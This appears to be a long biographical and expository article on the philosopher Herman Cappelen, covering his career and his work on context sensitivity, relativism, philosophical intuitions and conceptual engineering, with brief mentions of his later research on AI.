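# Herman Cappelen: from the philosophy of language to the philosophy of AI

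## Who is Herman Cappelen, and where has he studied and worked?

Herman Cappelen (born 1967) is a Norwegian philosopher and Chair Professor of Philosophy at the University of Hong Kong. He first became known for his work in the philosophy of language on how much a sentence's meaning depends on the situation in which someone says it. He then wrote about how philosophers argue and whether people can improve their concepts. Since 2021, much of his work has been about whether AI systems have minds and mean what they say, and whether they could destroy humanity.

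### From Balliol to St Andrews

As a teenager in Norway, Cappelen had the philosopher Arne Næss as a role model, he told Richard Marshall in an interview for *3:AM* magazine. He studied Philosophy, Politics and Economics at Balliol College, Oxford, and received his BA in 1989. Jonathan Barnes, a scholar of ancient philosophy, tutored him for most of his courses. When Cappelen asked whether he should pursue philosophy professionally, Barnes told him to do so only if he couldn't see himself doing anything else and thought he could do it better than anyone else. Cappelen "worked hard to ignore that advice", though he now thinks Barnes was right and that the profession is a bad choice for most people who love philosophy.

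He took his PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1996, with a dissertation called "The Metaphysics of Words and the Semantics of Quotation". The title refers to two puzzles. One is why a spoken "cat" and a written "cat" count as the same word, and the other is how the quotation marks in "'Cat' has three letters" make the sentence about the word rather than the animal. His advisors were Charles Chihara, Stephen Neale and John Searle. Searle is famous for arguing that running a computer program is never enough for understanding, a view that is hard to reconcile with what Cappelen now defends.

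His first job was at Vassar College in New York State. Before 2007 he also held posts at the University of Oslo and at Oxford, where he was a fellow of Somerville College. In 2007 he moved to the University of St Andrews in Scotland to take up the Arché chair. According to his old staff page at the University of Oslo, he held that chair for eight years and directed Arché for four of them.

Arché is a research centre for logic, language, metaphysics (the study of what there is) and epistemology (the study of knowledge). Crispin Wright, a philosopher of logic and language, founded it in 1998 and ran it until 2009, according to a biography from IUSS Pavia (2025), an Italian graduate school. Arché organised its research into large projects, each with its own postdoctoral fellows, doctoral students and visitors. Cappelen helped to lead two projects funded by the Arts and Humanities Research Council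 (AHRC), a British public funder.

The "Contextualism and Relativism" project began in April 2008 with close to £1 million in funding, according to Arché's announcement. The dispute behind it can be illustrated by two diners who disagree about a sauce. One calls it delicious, the other denies it, and neither seems to be mistaken. Contextualists explain this by supposing that each diner has made a claim about his or her own standard of taste, so the two claims do not contradict each other. Relativists accept that the diners contradict each other, and add that the truth of the disputed claim depends on the standards of whoever assesses it. Invariantists reject both explanations. They hold that the claim and its truth stay fixed and that something else varies, often what speakers convey beyond the literal content of their words.

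The team planned to follow this three-way dispute from language through knowledge, morals and taste to time and vagueness. It reported on Arché's *Contextualism and Relativism* page that by August 2010 it had held more than 70 seminars and 10 larger conferences and workshops. The page lists Cappelen as principal investigator, but the official record at the University of St Andrews lists Wright in that role and Cappelen as co-investigator, which is also how Cappelen describes himself. The records probably differ because Wright left in 2009 to found an institute in Aberdeen and Cappelen took over running the project day to day.

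The second project was on philosophical method, and Arché won close to £900,000 for it over four years from September 2008. Cappelen led it with Jessica Brown, and they studied intuitions, the judgments on which philosophers supposedly rest their theories. Both projects contributed to his books *Relativism and Monadic Truth* (2009), which attacks relativism, and *Philosophy without Intuitions* (2012).

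### Oslo, and a laboratory for concepts

Throughout his St Andrews years, Cappelen was also based at the University of Oslo. In 2007 the university opened the Centre for the Study of Mind in Nature (CSMN), which the Research Council of Norway funded as a national Centre of Excellence. Cappelen was among the original applicants. The centre's three branches studied human beings as linguistic, rational and moral agents. From 2007 to 2017 he directed the linguistic branch with Deirdre Wilson, a linguist from University College London and one of the leading theorists of how hearers work out what speakers mean. CSMN's *Annual Report 2014* lists among its researchers John Hawthorne and Josh Dever, who both later wrote about AI with Cappelen.

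He moved to Oslo as a professor in August 2015. Leiter Reports, a blog about the philosophy profession, reported the move in *Cappelen from St. Andrews to Oslo, plus other hires* (2014) and noted that he would keep a part-time post in Scotland. CSMN's funding was due to end in the summer of 2017, and he had already found a successor project. In *Research Grant Success* (2016), the University of St Andrews announced a five-year Norwegian grant of £2.5 million for work on conceptual engineering, which involves assessing the concepts we use and trying to improve, replace or abandon them. He held the grant with Øystein Linnebo, a philosopher of mathematics, and Camilla Serck-Hanssen, a Kant scholar. It paid for ConceptLab, the Oslo research group that the three of them led. According to the University of Oslo, ConceptLab ran from 2016 to 2022.

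ConceptLab was based on the idea that an inquiry can fail even when all its answers are correct, because its questions use the wrong concepts. Physicists, for example, made more progress once they had separated mass from weight. In the project's plan, which the University of Oslo published as *Our research themes*, the leaders proposed to look for such improvements deliberately, both across philosophy and outside it. Some of their cases were abstract, such as truth, infinity and negation, and others came from law and public life. The law of armed conflict, for instance, requires armies to distinguish combatants from civilians, but it is unclear how to classify a civilian contractor who does work that soldiers used to do. The leaders also allowed that some concepts may be beyond repair, in which case it might be best to stop using the word altogether. Cappelen has since proposed abandoning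 the word "democracy" and, more recently, "consciousness".

### Hong Kong

In 2020 he left both Oslo and the part-time post at St Andrews for Hong Kong. Daily Nous, another philosophy blog, announced the move in *Cappelen from Oslo to Hong Kong*. In Hong Kong he gained an institution for his work on AI, but his interest in the subject predates the move. In February 2020 he had presented a book project on AI to the ConceptLab seminar in Oslo.

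Cappelen founded the AI & Humanity Lab in 2022 and directs it with a large grant from the university. The Lab's early notice *Sharadin Fellowship* described a gradual build-up that spring, with full operation planned for the summer or autumn. Its members study how AI interacts with people and changes them. Most are philosophers, though the Lab calls its projects interdisciplinary. In its first two years, according to the Lab's *Cappelen on TV about AI and society*, it co-organised a London workshop on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT, and brought a series of foreign philosophers to Hong Kong. Cappelen and Matthew McKeever also won a public grant for 2023–24 to study whether AI systems and humans can understand each other. The Lab has since helped to run a yearly summer school on the philosophy of AI, first in Paris and in 2026 in Venice.

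The University of Hong Kong launched a master's degree in AI, Ethics and Society in September 2023, with Cappelen as director. In *Master of Arts in AI, Ethics and Society, launch in September 2023* (2023), the university called it the first of its kind in Asia, and the dean of arts said that the faculty had brought the launch forward to meet demand. The degree combines philosophy with computer science, law and social science, and was aimed partly at people planning to work in policy or business. In his statement, Cappelen hoped for better healthcare, education and transport, and worried about inequality, privacy, security and autonomy. He did not mention human extinction, but two years later he had a paper in print titled "AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?".

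Cappelen became editor of *Inquiry*, a general philosophy journal, in 2013. He also edits a series of short books on philosophy and AI for Cambridge University Press, which plans forty volumes. He has been a fellow of the Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters since 2008 and, by his own account in *About Me*, a member of the Academia Europaea since 2018. He is also a permanent member of the Institut International de Philosophie.

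For 2025–26 the Berggruen Institute, a foundation for research on politics and ideas, chose him and three others from 153 applicants as fellows at its centre at Peking University. His project is called "After 'Consciousness': Why It's Time to Abandon the C-Word". He wants researchers to stop asking whether AI systems are conscious, a question he considers badly formed, and to develop other terms for what they want to know about artificial minds. The first workshop took place in Hong Kong on 27 and 28 January 2026. He is still Chair Professor in Hong Kong, where he runs both the Lab and the master's programme.

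### The co-authors

Cappelen co-wrote eight of his eleven monographs, a count that includes three textbooks. His first co-author was Ernest Lepore, a philosopher of language at Rutgers University in New Jersey. They published *Insensitive Semantics* (2004), on context and meaning, and *Language Turned on Itself* (2007), on language about language, which had been the subject of Cappelen's dissertation. A collection of their papers, *Liberating Content*, followed in 2015.

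John Hawthorne works mainly on knowledge and metaphysics. He helped develop the idea that whether a person knows something depends partly on their practical interests, so the same evidence may be enough for knowledge when little is at stake but not when a lot is. He and Cappelen wrote *Relativism and Monadic Truth* (2009), edited *The Oxford Handbook of Philosophical Methodology* (2016) with Tamar Szabó Gendler, and have since written together on the danger of AI.

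Cappelen's most frequent collaborator is Josh Dever, of the University of Texas at Austin. Dever has worked with Cappelen for most of Cappelen's career, as outside auditor of the first Arché project, a researcher at CSMN and a visiting fellow of ConceptLab. Their first book, *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), argues against the idea that words such as "I" and "now" express a special kind of thought that no other words could capture. They then wrote three introductions to the philosophy of language (2016, 2018 and 2019) and *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen's first book on AI. The AI & Humanity Lab's *People* page lists a second AI book by the pair, *Going Whole Hog*, as forthcoming. Dever was also the third author, with Cappelen and Hawthorne, of the "Armageddon" paper, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025.

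Simon Goldstein is the newcomer among the four partners and the only one who names AI safety as a main field of research. He wrote his doctorate at Rutgers on the theory of meaning and later worked at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. He visited the Lab in the autumn of 2023 before joining the University of Hong Kong as an associate professor. He, Cappelen and Hawthorne wrote "AI Survival Stories", which classifies the ways humanity might escape destruction by AI.

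### Content and externalism

Two notions come up in nearly everything these people have written together, and neither is hard to grasp from an ordinary case.

Content is the claim about the world that a sentence or belief expresses. For example, Anna texts Ben on Friday, "The bakery is closing early today," and on Saturday Ben tells a neighbour, "The bakery closed early yesterday." Their words differ but the content is the same, so if Anna was right, Ben is too. If Ben had repeated Anna's words as his own on Saturday, he would have made a different claim, about Saturday, which might well have been false. So we can't tell whether two people have said the same thing just by comparing their words. This matters to Cappelen because people in different situations do pass on information, and agree and disagree with one another. He told Marshall that more or less all his work on context had been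 an attempt to explain how they do this.

Externalism is the view that what words and thoughts are about depends on the speaker's history and surroundings as well as what is in the speaker's head. For example, on her first day in an office, Mia overhears two colleagues mention someone called Okafor. At lunch she asks them, "Is Okafor coming on Friday?" Her question is about the person they mentioned, and they can answer it, even though she knows nothing that would distinguish that person from anyone else with the same name. If they had been talking about a different Okafor, her question would have been about that person instead, even if everything in her head had been the same.

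A semanticist can simply record that Mia's word "Okafor" refers to a certain woman in the accounts department. The question of what makes the name refer to her and not to someone else belongs to metasemantics. Externalists usually answer that Mia took the name from her colleagues, who took it from others, in a chain that runs back to the people who first used it for this woman. Saul Kripke made this picture famous in *Naming and Necessity*, which Cappelen calls "almost entirely true".

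One difficulty for this picture is that names sometimes come to refer to something else by accident. When someone in the chain misunderstands a name and others copy the mistake, a simple chain back to the first use leads to the wrong thing. Louis deRosset discussed this problem in a talk at the University of Oslo in March 2020, a month after Cappelen had presented his AI project to the same seminar. DeRosset's solution was to give the community a larger role. He argued that even when someone uses a name for the first time, what it refers to may depend on other speakers' conventions and on their success in referring, which makes the explanation depend even less on the individual speaker's mind.

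## What did his books on language argue about context and shared meaning?

When Ben passed on Anna's news about the bakery, he only had to replace "today" with "yesterday". Many other words also seem to change meaning with the situation, but for most of them nobody knows what the replacement would be. A child who counts as smart in kindergarten, for example, may not count as smart among rocket scientists. Cappelen and Dever's textbook *Context and Communication* (2016) discusses a case in which a prison term depended on such a shift. In *Smith v. United States*, the law added at least five years to the sentence of anyone who "uses" a firearm in a drug crime. Smith had offered his gun in exchange for drugs, and the judges disagreed about whether that counted as using it.

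If the meanings of so many words shift with context, it is hard to see how people pass on what they have heard, as they do all the time. Cappelen calls this the problem of shared content. Suppose someone tells you, "Samantha, who is very smart, loves her friend Alex." To pass this on next week, you need more than the sentence itself, because "smart", "loves" and "friend" may express something else by then. You could also remember the relevant features of the original conversation, but not even specialists know what those are. You could translate the sentence into one whose meaning never shifts, if there is one, but people don't do that.

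One response, from Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson (Cappelen's colleague in Oslo), is that communication can succeed when the hearer's thought merely resembles the speaker's. Cappelen and Dever object that resemblance is too weak a requirement. If Jill says that the US has fifty states, she has not said that it has forty-nine, even though the numbers are close.

### The short list

Cappelen and Lepore's *Insensitive Semantics* (2005, though Cappelen dates it to 2004) denies that so many words change what they contribute to a sentence from one context to another. It allows a short list of obvious cases, such as "I", "you", "here", "now", "that" and "yesterday", together with tense. On this view, once you know who "I" is and which day "yesterday" was, the situation adds nothing more to the content of the sentence.

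Few of their colleagues agreed. In *A Tall Tale*, a defence of the book, Cappelen and Lepore wrote, "It often feels as if we have only opponents." They call them contextualists. Moderate contextualists add words such as "tall", "ready" and "know" to the list. Radical contextualists, including John Searle, who had advised Cappelen's dissertation, think that every sentence is context-sensitive.

Cappelen and Lepore argue that the moderates' own arguments lead to the radical view. The usual argument for counting "tall" as context-sensitive is that "Leo is tall" seems true in a class of ten-year-olds and false at a basketball trial. But one can imagine such a pair of situations for almost any sentence. "The apple is red" seems true of a red-skinned apple when people are sorting apples by skin, and false of the same apple when they are looking for a disease that reddens the flesh. Moderates also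 argue that "Steel isn't strong enough" is incomplete until we know what the steel is meant to be strong enough for. Cappelen and Lepore reply that "John went to the gym" also leaves open whether he went inside or only walked to the vicinity, and whether he was sleepwalking. They add that radicals can't explain how people in different situations ever say the same thing.

Kent Bach, a philosopher at San Francisco State University, thinks this is too hasty. In *The Excluded Middle* (2006), he points out that one can always ask for more detail, but the answer matters only if the sentence makes no claim without it. "John went to the gym" makes a claim whether or not he was sleepwalking. Bach admits that it is often hard to tell which sentences make a claim on their own, but it doesn't follow that they all do.

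### "Anna is ready"

Cappelen and Lepore rely mainly on reports to decide which words belong on the list of context-sensitive words. If Sarah-Jane says "I went to Ottawa", Rich can't report this by saying "Sarah-Jane said that I went to Ottawa", because "I" would then refer to Rich. A context-sensitive word usually prevents an accurate word-for-word report.

Suppose Anna's teacher says "Anna is ready" in a conversation about an exam, and her brother says it while a taxi waits to take her to the airport. If you later hear about both conversations, you can truly report that the teacher said that Anna was ready, that her brother said that Anna was ready, and that both of them said so. Only the tense has changed, and tense is on the list, so "ready" stays off it. The book has a similar example about a man called John, which Zucchi (2022) quotes in *The debate on context sensitivity*, a set of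 lecture slides from Milan.

Cappelen and Lepore also check whether we can combine what different people have said. If one person says "Yesterday John left" and another says "Yesterday Bill left" on a different day, we can't conclude that John and Bill left yesterday. They think "weighs" is different. An astronaut in full gear steps onto a scale on an unexplored planet, and it shows 80 kg. Jones, at home and naked before breakfast, also gets 80 kg. They find it natural to say that both weigh 80 kg, and they conclude that "weighs" doesn't shift with context. The example is bold because the astronaut and Jones could have very different masses.

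According to semantic minimalism, the teacher and the brother both said that Anna is ready, and that is the whole of the sentence's minimal content. The sentence doesn't mean that she is ready for something or other. If it did, "Anna is not ready" would mean that she is ready for nothing at all, which is not what a worried teacher would mean.

The two remarks differ because of everything else the speakers said. The teacher also said that Anna was ready for the exam, while the brother also said that she was ready to leave and perhaps that the driver could start the engine. This view is called speech act pluralism, and reports of what people say provide separate evidence for it. If a suspect confesses, "I'm the one who killed Smith," the police can correctly report that he said he was guilty. If Smith was a Swede, and that matters to the people listening, they can also report that he said he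 had killed a Swede. Cappelen and Lepore go further and hold that what a speaker said depends partly on the situation of whoever reports it later, a view that, as far as they knew, nobody else held.

### Ready for what?

An obvious objection is that nobody is just ready, without being ready for something. Cappelen and Lepore reply that a theory of meaning doesn't have to explain what readiness is, any more than it has to explain what change is. They add that supplying the missing detail doesn't settle the meaning. "Tall for a giraffe" still leaves open whether we measure to the tip of the ear or the hair on it, whether the neck is stretched or relaxed, and whether we compare the giraffe with all living giraffes or only French ones. "Ready for the exam" is open in the same way, since Anna may be ready to pass but not to get the top mark. This is a problem for contextualists, but it doesn't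 show that there is such a thing as plain readiness.

Emma Borg raised a more precise problem, which Zucchi also quotes. Jill may be ready for a party but not for an exam. "Jill is ready" and "Jill is not ready" then both seem true, although on the minimalist view one is the negation of the other. Cappelen and Lepore could answer that only one of the minimal contents is true, and that the other sentence seems true because of something else its speaker said. But then one of two well-informed speakers has also said something false, and it is unclear how anyone could find out which.

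Bach offers a solution that keeps the short list. He says you can be hungry without being hungry for anything in particular, but you can't be ready without being ready for something. On his view, "Anna is ready" has the same content in every context, but that content is only a fragment of a claim, and the speaker has to mean something more. Cappelen and Lepore replied, in *Kent Bach on Minimalism for Dummies*, that no argument in their book depended on every sentence expressing a complete claim. In *From the strange to the bizarre*, Bach mocked their habit of "repeatedly incanting" that "John is ready" expresses the proposition that John is ready. Bach seems to have the stronger argument, because a word-for-word report would work just as well if the two speakers shared only a fragment of a claim.

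François Recanati, a French contextualist, denied that minimal content plays any part in how people understand each other. Cappelen and Lepore answer that people can fall back on it when they misjudge each other or the situation. A stranger who overhears "Anna is ready" at least knows that the topic is Anna and her readiness, and not "Sprite cans, Sweden, Britney Spears or pig ears". That is true, though the stranger could learn as much from Bach's fragment. Later attempts to give minimal content a larger role have also met with objections. In 2016 Anders Schoubye and Andreas Stokke proposed that minimal content and the question under discussion together determine what a speaker says. *Tipper is ready but he is not strong enough* (2020) argues that this proposal includes some things that speakers don't say and misses others that they do.

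Cappelen has since criticized the 2004 view. In their textbook, he and Dever call it "Mysterious-Minimalism" and doubt that the contents it posits would be worth remembering or passing on. But he hasn't dropped the subject, and his list *Some Papers* includes a 2019 chapter that applies minimalism and pluralism to the word "knows".

### Do the tests work?

John Hawthorne criticized the book before he became Cappelen's co-author. His article *Testing for context-dependence* (Hawthorne, 2006) appeared in the same journal issue as Bach's, and he and Cappelen published their first joint paper in 2007.

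One of his examples, which Zucchi reproduces, is "nearby". Ernie, in New York, says that a nearby restaurant has good Vietnamese food. Hawthorne, in Birmingham, can report that Ernie said that a nearby restaurant has good Vietnamese food, even though "nearby" depends on a place. The report works because everyone is still thinking about New York. The same may be true in Anna's case, since telling the story of her exam gets your listeners in the café thinking about the exam.

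Hawthorne also found that the two tests can disagree. If a car goes to Ernie's left and he says "It went left", someone facing him can report that Ernie said it went left, even though it went to her right. But if Ernie sees a ball moving to his left and she sees a balloon moving to hers, they can't combine their remarks into "The ball and the balloon are moving left". So "left" doesn't shift with context by the first test, but it does by the second.

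Hawthorne's most damaging point is that people use "said that" carelessly. We can say that an Oxford student in the 1860s said he was going to see a grinder, even though he meant a private tutor and we don't use the word that way. So we may learn little more from "Both of them said that Anna was ready" than that both used those words. In their *Reply to Hawthorne*, Cappelen and Lepore called his challenges interesting but denied that they threatened anything in the book.

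Wieland applies Cappelen and Lepore's own report test in *Context Sensitivity and Indirect Reports* and finds far more context sensitivity than minimalists accept. Clapp (2016), reviewing the pair's collected papers in *Liberating Content*, found a conflict between the two halves of their theory. If what Anna's brother said depends on who is reporting him, then "said that" seems to shift with context, yet it isn't on their short list of context-sensitive expressions. If "said that" doesn't shift, the boldest part of pluralism is false. Cappelen and Lepore concede that one of their early papers probably should be read as arguing that it does shift.

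### Is truth relative?

*Relativism and Monadic Truth* (2009), which Cappelen wrote with Hawthorne, examines relativism, another way to explain shared content. In the dispute over the sauce, relativists agree with minimalists that the diners share a single claim, but hold that its truth varies from one diner to the other. Cappelen told Marshall that he sees relativism as minimalism combined with "some objectionable views about truth".

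Relativists try to make "true for her" sound less strange by pointing to possible worlds, the ways things might have been. The claim that there are talking donkeys is false in the actual world but true in some other possible world, so many semanticists treat truth as a relation between a claim and a world. Relativists argue that if truth is already relative to worlds, it could also be relative to people's tastes.

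Cappelen and Hawthorne deny that truth is relative even to possible worlds. They hold that truth is monadic, meaning that it is a property a claim simply has or lacks. If Norwegians like fish, then the claim that Norwegians like fish is true, and it doesn't have to be true relative to anything. We can still talk about truth at another world, but we have to explain it in terms of plain truth, roughly as what would have been true if that world had been actual. On this view, relativists can't cite possible worlds as a precedent for making truth relative to other things.

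This removes one argument for relativism, but the relativist can still appeal to the disagreements themselves. In *Reply to Lasersohn, MacFarlane, and Richard*, Cappelen and Hawthorne (2010) answer that these often disappear when we look closely. Jim wakes with a terrible toothache and says, "Today won't be fun." His friend, who has a birthday party, says, "Today will be fun." The friend wouldn't say that Jim had contradicted him. Cappelen and Hawthorne explain such cases by letting "fun" depend on whose fun is in question. This contextualist explanation is hard to reconcile with the short list of 2004, which doesn't include "fun". They also changed their minds about evidence, and now give the most weight to reports that two people disagree, less to reports that they agree, and much less still to reports that they both said something.

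Mark Richard, a critic of Cappelen and Hawthorne, suggested that two people really disagree only if it is appropriate to judge both by the same standard. They reply with the example of a five-year-old who says that fish fingers are tasty and an adult who says they aren't. Judging the child by adult taste is the kind of chauvinism that relativists want to avoid. But if we judge each by their own taste, there is no disagreement left for relativism to explain.

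### Is "I" special?

Cappelen's first book with Dever, *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), is about a case made famous by the American philosopher John Perry. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper whose torn sack was making the mess, and stopped only when he thought "I am making a mess". Many philosophers concluded that first-person thoughts do something that no others can. Cappelen and Dever reply that names raise the same puzzle, since you can know that Superman is in the room without knowing that Clark Kent is. In Cappelen's own summary, the whole topic of essentially first-person thought "is an illusion". The most serious objection is that learning that Clark Kent is Superman solves the puzzle about names, whereas Perry could learn every fact about a shopper called John Perry and still not know that he was that shopper. Cappelen and Dever answer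 that he may not need to know this to act, because the belief that John Perry is making a mess could lead him to stop without any further thought about who he is.

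## What did he argue about intuitions and about changing concepts?

A year before Cappelen and Dever dismissed first-person thought as an illusion, Cappelen had made a similar case against the view that philosophers rely on intuitions. Philosophers often test a theory against an imagined case. Keith Lehrer, for instance, imagined Mr Truetemp, who has a device in his head that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature, though he doesn't know it is there. Lehrer thought that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, which would count against any theory that treats every reliably produced true belief as knowledge. On the usual description, philosophers have an intuition about such a case and use it as evidence.

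*Philosophy without Intuitions* (2012) attacks the claim that philosophers rely on intuitions as evidence, which Cappelen calls Centrality. Ichikawa (2012), in *Review of Philosophy Without Intuitions*, quotes his thesis that "on no sensible construal" of the key words is this true of philosophers in general. Experimental philosophers were arguing that intuitions are too unreliable to use, and others were defending their use, but Cappelen thought neither side had shown that philosophers rely on them in the first place. In *Précis of Philosophy without Intuitions*, he compares both sides to someone who claims that philosophers eat carrots while writing about thought experiments and then studies the effects. We would first want to know what philosophers actually eat before listening to such a person.

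### What "intuitively" does

Philosophers say "intuitively" all the time, which is an obvious piece of evidence for Centrality. Cappelen told Marshall that the habit spread from the 1970s like a "verbal virus", and that he has no satisfying explanation of why. He thinks the word is mostly a hedge. Someone who says "Intuitively, Truetemp doesn't know" commits herself a little less than someone who says flatly that he doesn't. Elsewhere, "intuitive" describes what we believed before we had a theory, or the answer we would give without much thought, and none of these uses refers to a source of evidence.

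A passage in Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* is harder to explain away. Kripke says that having "intuitive content" is "very heavy evidence in favor of anything", and that he doesn't know what more conclusive evidence there could be. The philosopher John Bengson took this as a plain case of relying on intuitions. Cappelen replies that just before this, Kripke had described a notion without intuitive content as one "which means nothing to the ordinary man". On this reading, Kripke means that if a notion makes sense to people with no theory, that is very good evidence that it makes sense. Cappelen admits that "in favor of anything" doesn't fit this reading naturally, but points out that the book is a transcript of spoken lectures.

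Malmgren (2013), reviewing *Philosophy Without Intuitions*, complains that all this takes up more than a third of the book and refutes an argument nobody had made, since calling a judgment an intuition obviously doesn't turn it into evidence. Malmgren thinks the important question is how philosophers then use the judgment.

### The violinist

In the rest of the book, Cappelen collected three marks of an intuition from other philosophers. It has a special feel, as when something just strikes you as true. It depends only on competence with the relevant concepts, so understanding the word "know" would be enough to judge Truetemp's case. And it justifies other claims without needing justification itself, a feature he calls "Rock". He then read the texts that introduced the most famous thought experiments and found none of the three. Often the author had argued for the verdict, as Lehrer did for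 his. Ichikawa, though not convinced by the book's conclusion, agrees that later discussions tend to forget these arguments.

One of the cases comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1971 defence of abortion. You wake up in hospital attached to an unconscious violinist. His admirers have kidnapped you because only your kidneys can keep him alive. Thomson holds that you may detach yourself, even though he will die.

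Cappelen thinks we judge such a case by drawing on what we already know about how people may treat one another. Much of this knowledge is tacit. You know that more than 32,184 people live in Belgium, although you have probably never thought about it. Knowledge of this kind has no special feel, and it goes well beyond understanding the words "wrong" and "kidnap". Because it supports the judgment, the judgment isn't Rock, even if you would struggle to explain how. He explains Kripke's cases the same way. A man who can say only that Feynman is "a physicist or something" still refers to Feynman when he uses the name. We can tell because we have seen people use names all our lives, and we can give a few reasons, such as that others would blame him for saying false things about Feynman.

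The explanation works better for Feynman than for the violinist. When Cappelen defends his reading, he discusses the judgment that it is wrong to kidnap someone and connect her to a violinist, which hardly anyone would dispute. Thomson also needs the judgment that the victim may leave, and what we know about how to treat people seems to give reasons both for and against that. Cappelen grants that on his reading her argument needs some additional support, but says the same is true of every interesting claim in philosophy.

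### Replies from the defenders of intuition

David Chalmers suggested in *Intuitions in philosophy* (2014) that the three marks may not capture what philosophers ordinarily mean by an intuition. He proposed a less demanding definition, on which a claim is intuitive if its justification doesn't come from argument, perception or another familiar source. Cappelen objects that this requires too little. He has no evidence that Tottenham is bigger than Oxford, and coming to believe it by reading tea leaves wouldn't make it intuitive. Chalmers could add that an intuitive claim has to seem obvious, but that would bring back the special feel that Cappelen couldn't find in the texts.

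Chalmers also pointed out that chains of justification have to end somewhere. Cappelen accepts that they may, but doubts that they end in verdicts about strange cases, which are usually puzzling and depend on much other knowledge. Ichikawa describes a related argument without endorsing it. You can see that it is sunny in Vancouver, but you can't perceive that Truetemp lacks knowledge. If Lehrer had arguments for that verdict, their premises also need justification, which seemingly only an intuition could provide. Cappelen's answer would again be tacit knowledge. That is plausible for names, since we have heard people use them, but it is less clear how we could have learned from experience that the victim may leave the violinist.

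Malmgren thinks that Cappelen refuted some theories about intuitions and mistakenly concluded that there are no intuitions. She would start from examples, among them the judgment about the violinist, and say as little as possible about what they have in common. Roughly, they are judgments about test cases that a thinker uses in her reasoning even though she can't fully identify the grounds for them. Cappelen himself says that the grounds of such judgments are often hidden from us. So on Malmgren's definition, he too believes that philosophers rely on intuitions, and his arguments only count against a picture of them as instant, unsupported insights.

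### A science of nothing?

Cappelen wrote the book partly to show that experimental philosophy is misguided. Stephen Stich and his students started the movement by giving people short descriptions of philosophers' cases and recording their verdicts, which appeared to vary between groups and to depend on irrelevant factors. Cappelen told Marshall that this was "a complete waste of time", because the researchers were studying something philosophers don't do. He added that the movement was creating the practice it had set out to destroy, since experimental philosophers were now the only ones who relied on intuitions.

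Jonathan Weinberg, one of the movement's leaders, replied that Cappelen had made Rock too easy to rule out by treating any argument for a claim, or any hesitation about it, as enough to show that the author wasn't relying on an intuition. Cappelen denies having said this. He says arguments count against Rock only if they play a significant role in the discussion, and even then other evidence can outweigh them. Weinberg also listed conditions under which a text does not rely on intuitions, for instance when the author argues directly for the claim. Cappelen welcomed the list and pointed out that no experimental philosopher had checked those conditions before running a survey.

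He also argues that the surveys measure the wrong thing. In his view, Thomson's evidence is that kidnapping the victim is wrong, not that we think it is, and we can't find out whether it is wrong with a questionnaire. So it wouldn't matter if people in Uruguay stopped agreeing with her after eating pizza. This argument seems hasty, because if pizza changed people's verdicts, we would have some reason to distrust those verdicts, whatever the evidence for them was. Cappelen conceded in a footnote that he no longer thought he had put his original criticism of the movement in exactly the right way.

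Edouard Machery tried to save the experiments by giving up intuitions. In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), he agrees with Cappelen that verdicts about thought experiments are ordinary judgments. But he thinks these verdicts are unreliable because the cases are unusual, separate properties that normally go together, and make it hard to separate their point from the details of the story. In *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2022), Cappelen compares keeping the experiments while giving up intuitions to rejecting the theory behind acupuncture but keeping the needles.

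Cappelen replies to Machery that unusual cases aren't always hard to judge. In his example, two pink elephants, an orange one and a grey one are in a room, and seven more orange ones walk in. Nobody has ever met such a case, but anyone can work out that there are now eight orange elephants. Machery could concede this and argue instead that cases are hard to judge when they separate properties that usually go together. Truetemp, for example, has beliefs that are always accurate but no reason to trust them, and this may be what makes people unsure what to say about him. Cappelen thinks his criticism also applies to this feature, but he leaves the details "as an exercise for the reader".

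### What should our words mean?

Machery ends his book by proposing that philosophers revise concepts, by which he means the information that comes to mind automatically when we think about something. Cappelen objects that people who try to revise concepts usually want to change what a word applies to. He had already written a book about such changes, *Fixing Language* (2018).

The book is about conceptual engineering, which aims to improve our concepts and which ConceptLab was also working on in Oslo. In *Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering*, Koch, Löhr and Pinder (2023) give the example of a philosopher who says that state-sponsored cyberattacks on central military or civilian targets are always acts of war. She could be describing how people use the word "war", or what war really is. But she could also be proposing that we use the word to include such attacks. If so, she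 is doing conceptual engineering, and it is no objection that most people don't use the word that way yet.

In *Conceptual Engineering* (2018), a paper that grew out of the book, Cappelen argues that every philosopher should ask what their central words ought to mean, and not just what they do mean. Any word could have had a slightly different meaning. Philosophers have proposed hundreds of definitions of "knows" that differ only in unusual cases, and the English word presumably matches one of them. It got that meaning through a messy process that nobody directed, so it would be amazing if that meaning were the best one available.

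In the book he goes further and rejects purely descriptive philosophy, because he thinks we should be suspicious of all our words, including the ones we use to describe things. Steffen Koch objects in his *Review of Herman Cappelen, Fixing Language* that this leaves us with no words we can trust to fix the others. He thinks conceptual engineers have to describe a concept's faults before they can fix it, and that they can work on one concept at a time, trusting the rest for the moment.

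### Why the engineer has so little control

Cappelen's account of conceptual engineering doesn't rely on concepts, because he finds every theory of them too contentious. On his account, conceptual engineering changes a word's extension, the things it applies to, and its intension, which determines what it would apply to in any possible situation. For example, if a philosopher succeeded in extending "war" to cyberattacks, the word would apply to both actual and possible ones.

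To bring this about, she has to change whatever makes the word apply to what it does now. For an externalist, that includes how people first used the word, what experts take it to mean, how everyone has used it since and what the world is like. Cappelen points out in *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control* that nobody can change the past, much of which is unknowable, or control the billions of occasions on which people use an English word. Even if we knew all these facts, we wouldn't know how they combine to fix a meaning. He concludes that the process is mostly inscrutable and beyond our control, but that "nonetheless we will and should keep trying", as we do with raising children or lowering the crime rate in Baltimore.

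Laura and François Schroeter described this as "flailing about" in the hope of stumbling in a better direction. Cappelen replies that we can assess a word and propose a better meaning for it, even though we can't control whether others adopt it. He compares this to lecturing, where he can't control how much his students get out of it but isn't flailing about. He is baffled that so many colleagues disagree with him about control. "If English were easy to change, it would collapse," he says, because its billions of speakers want different things.

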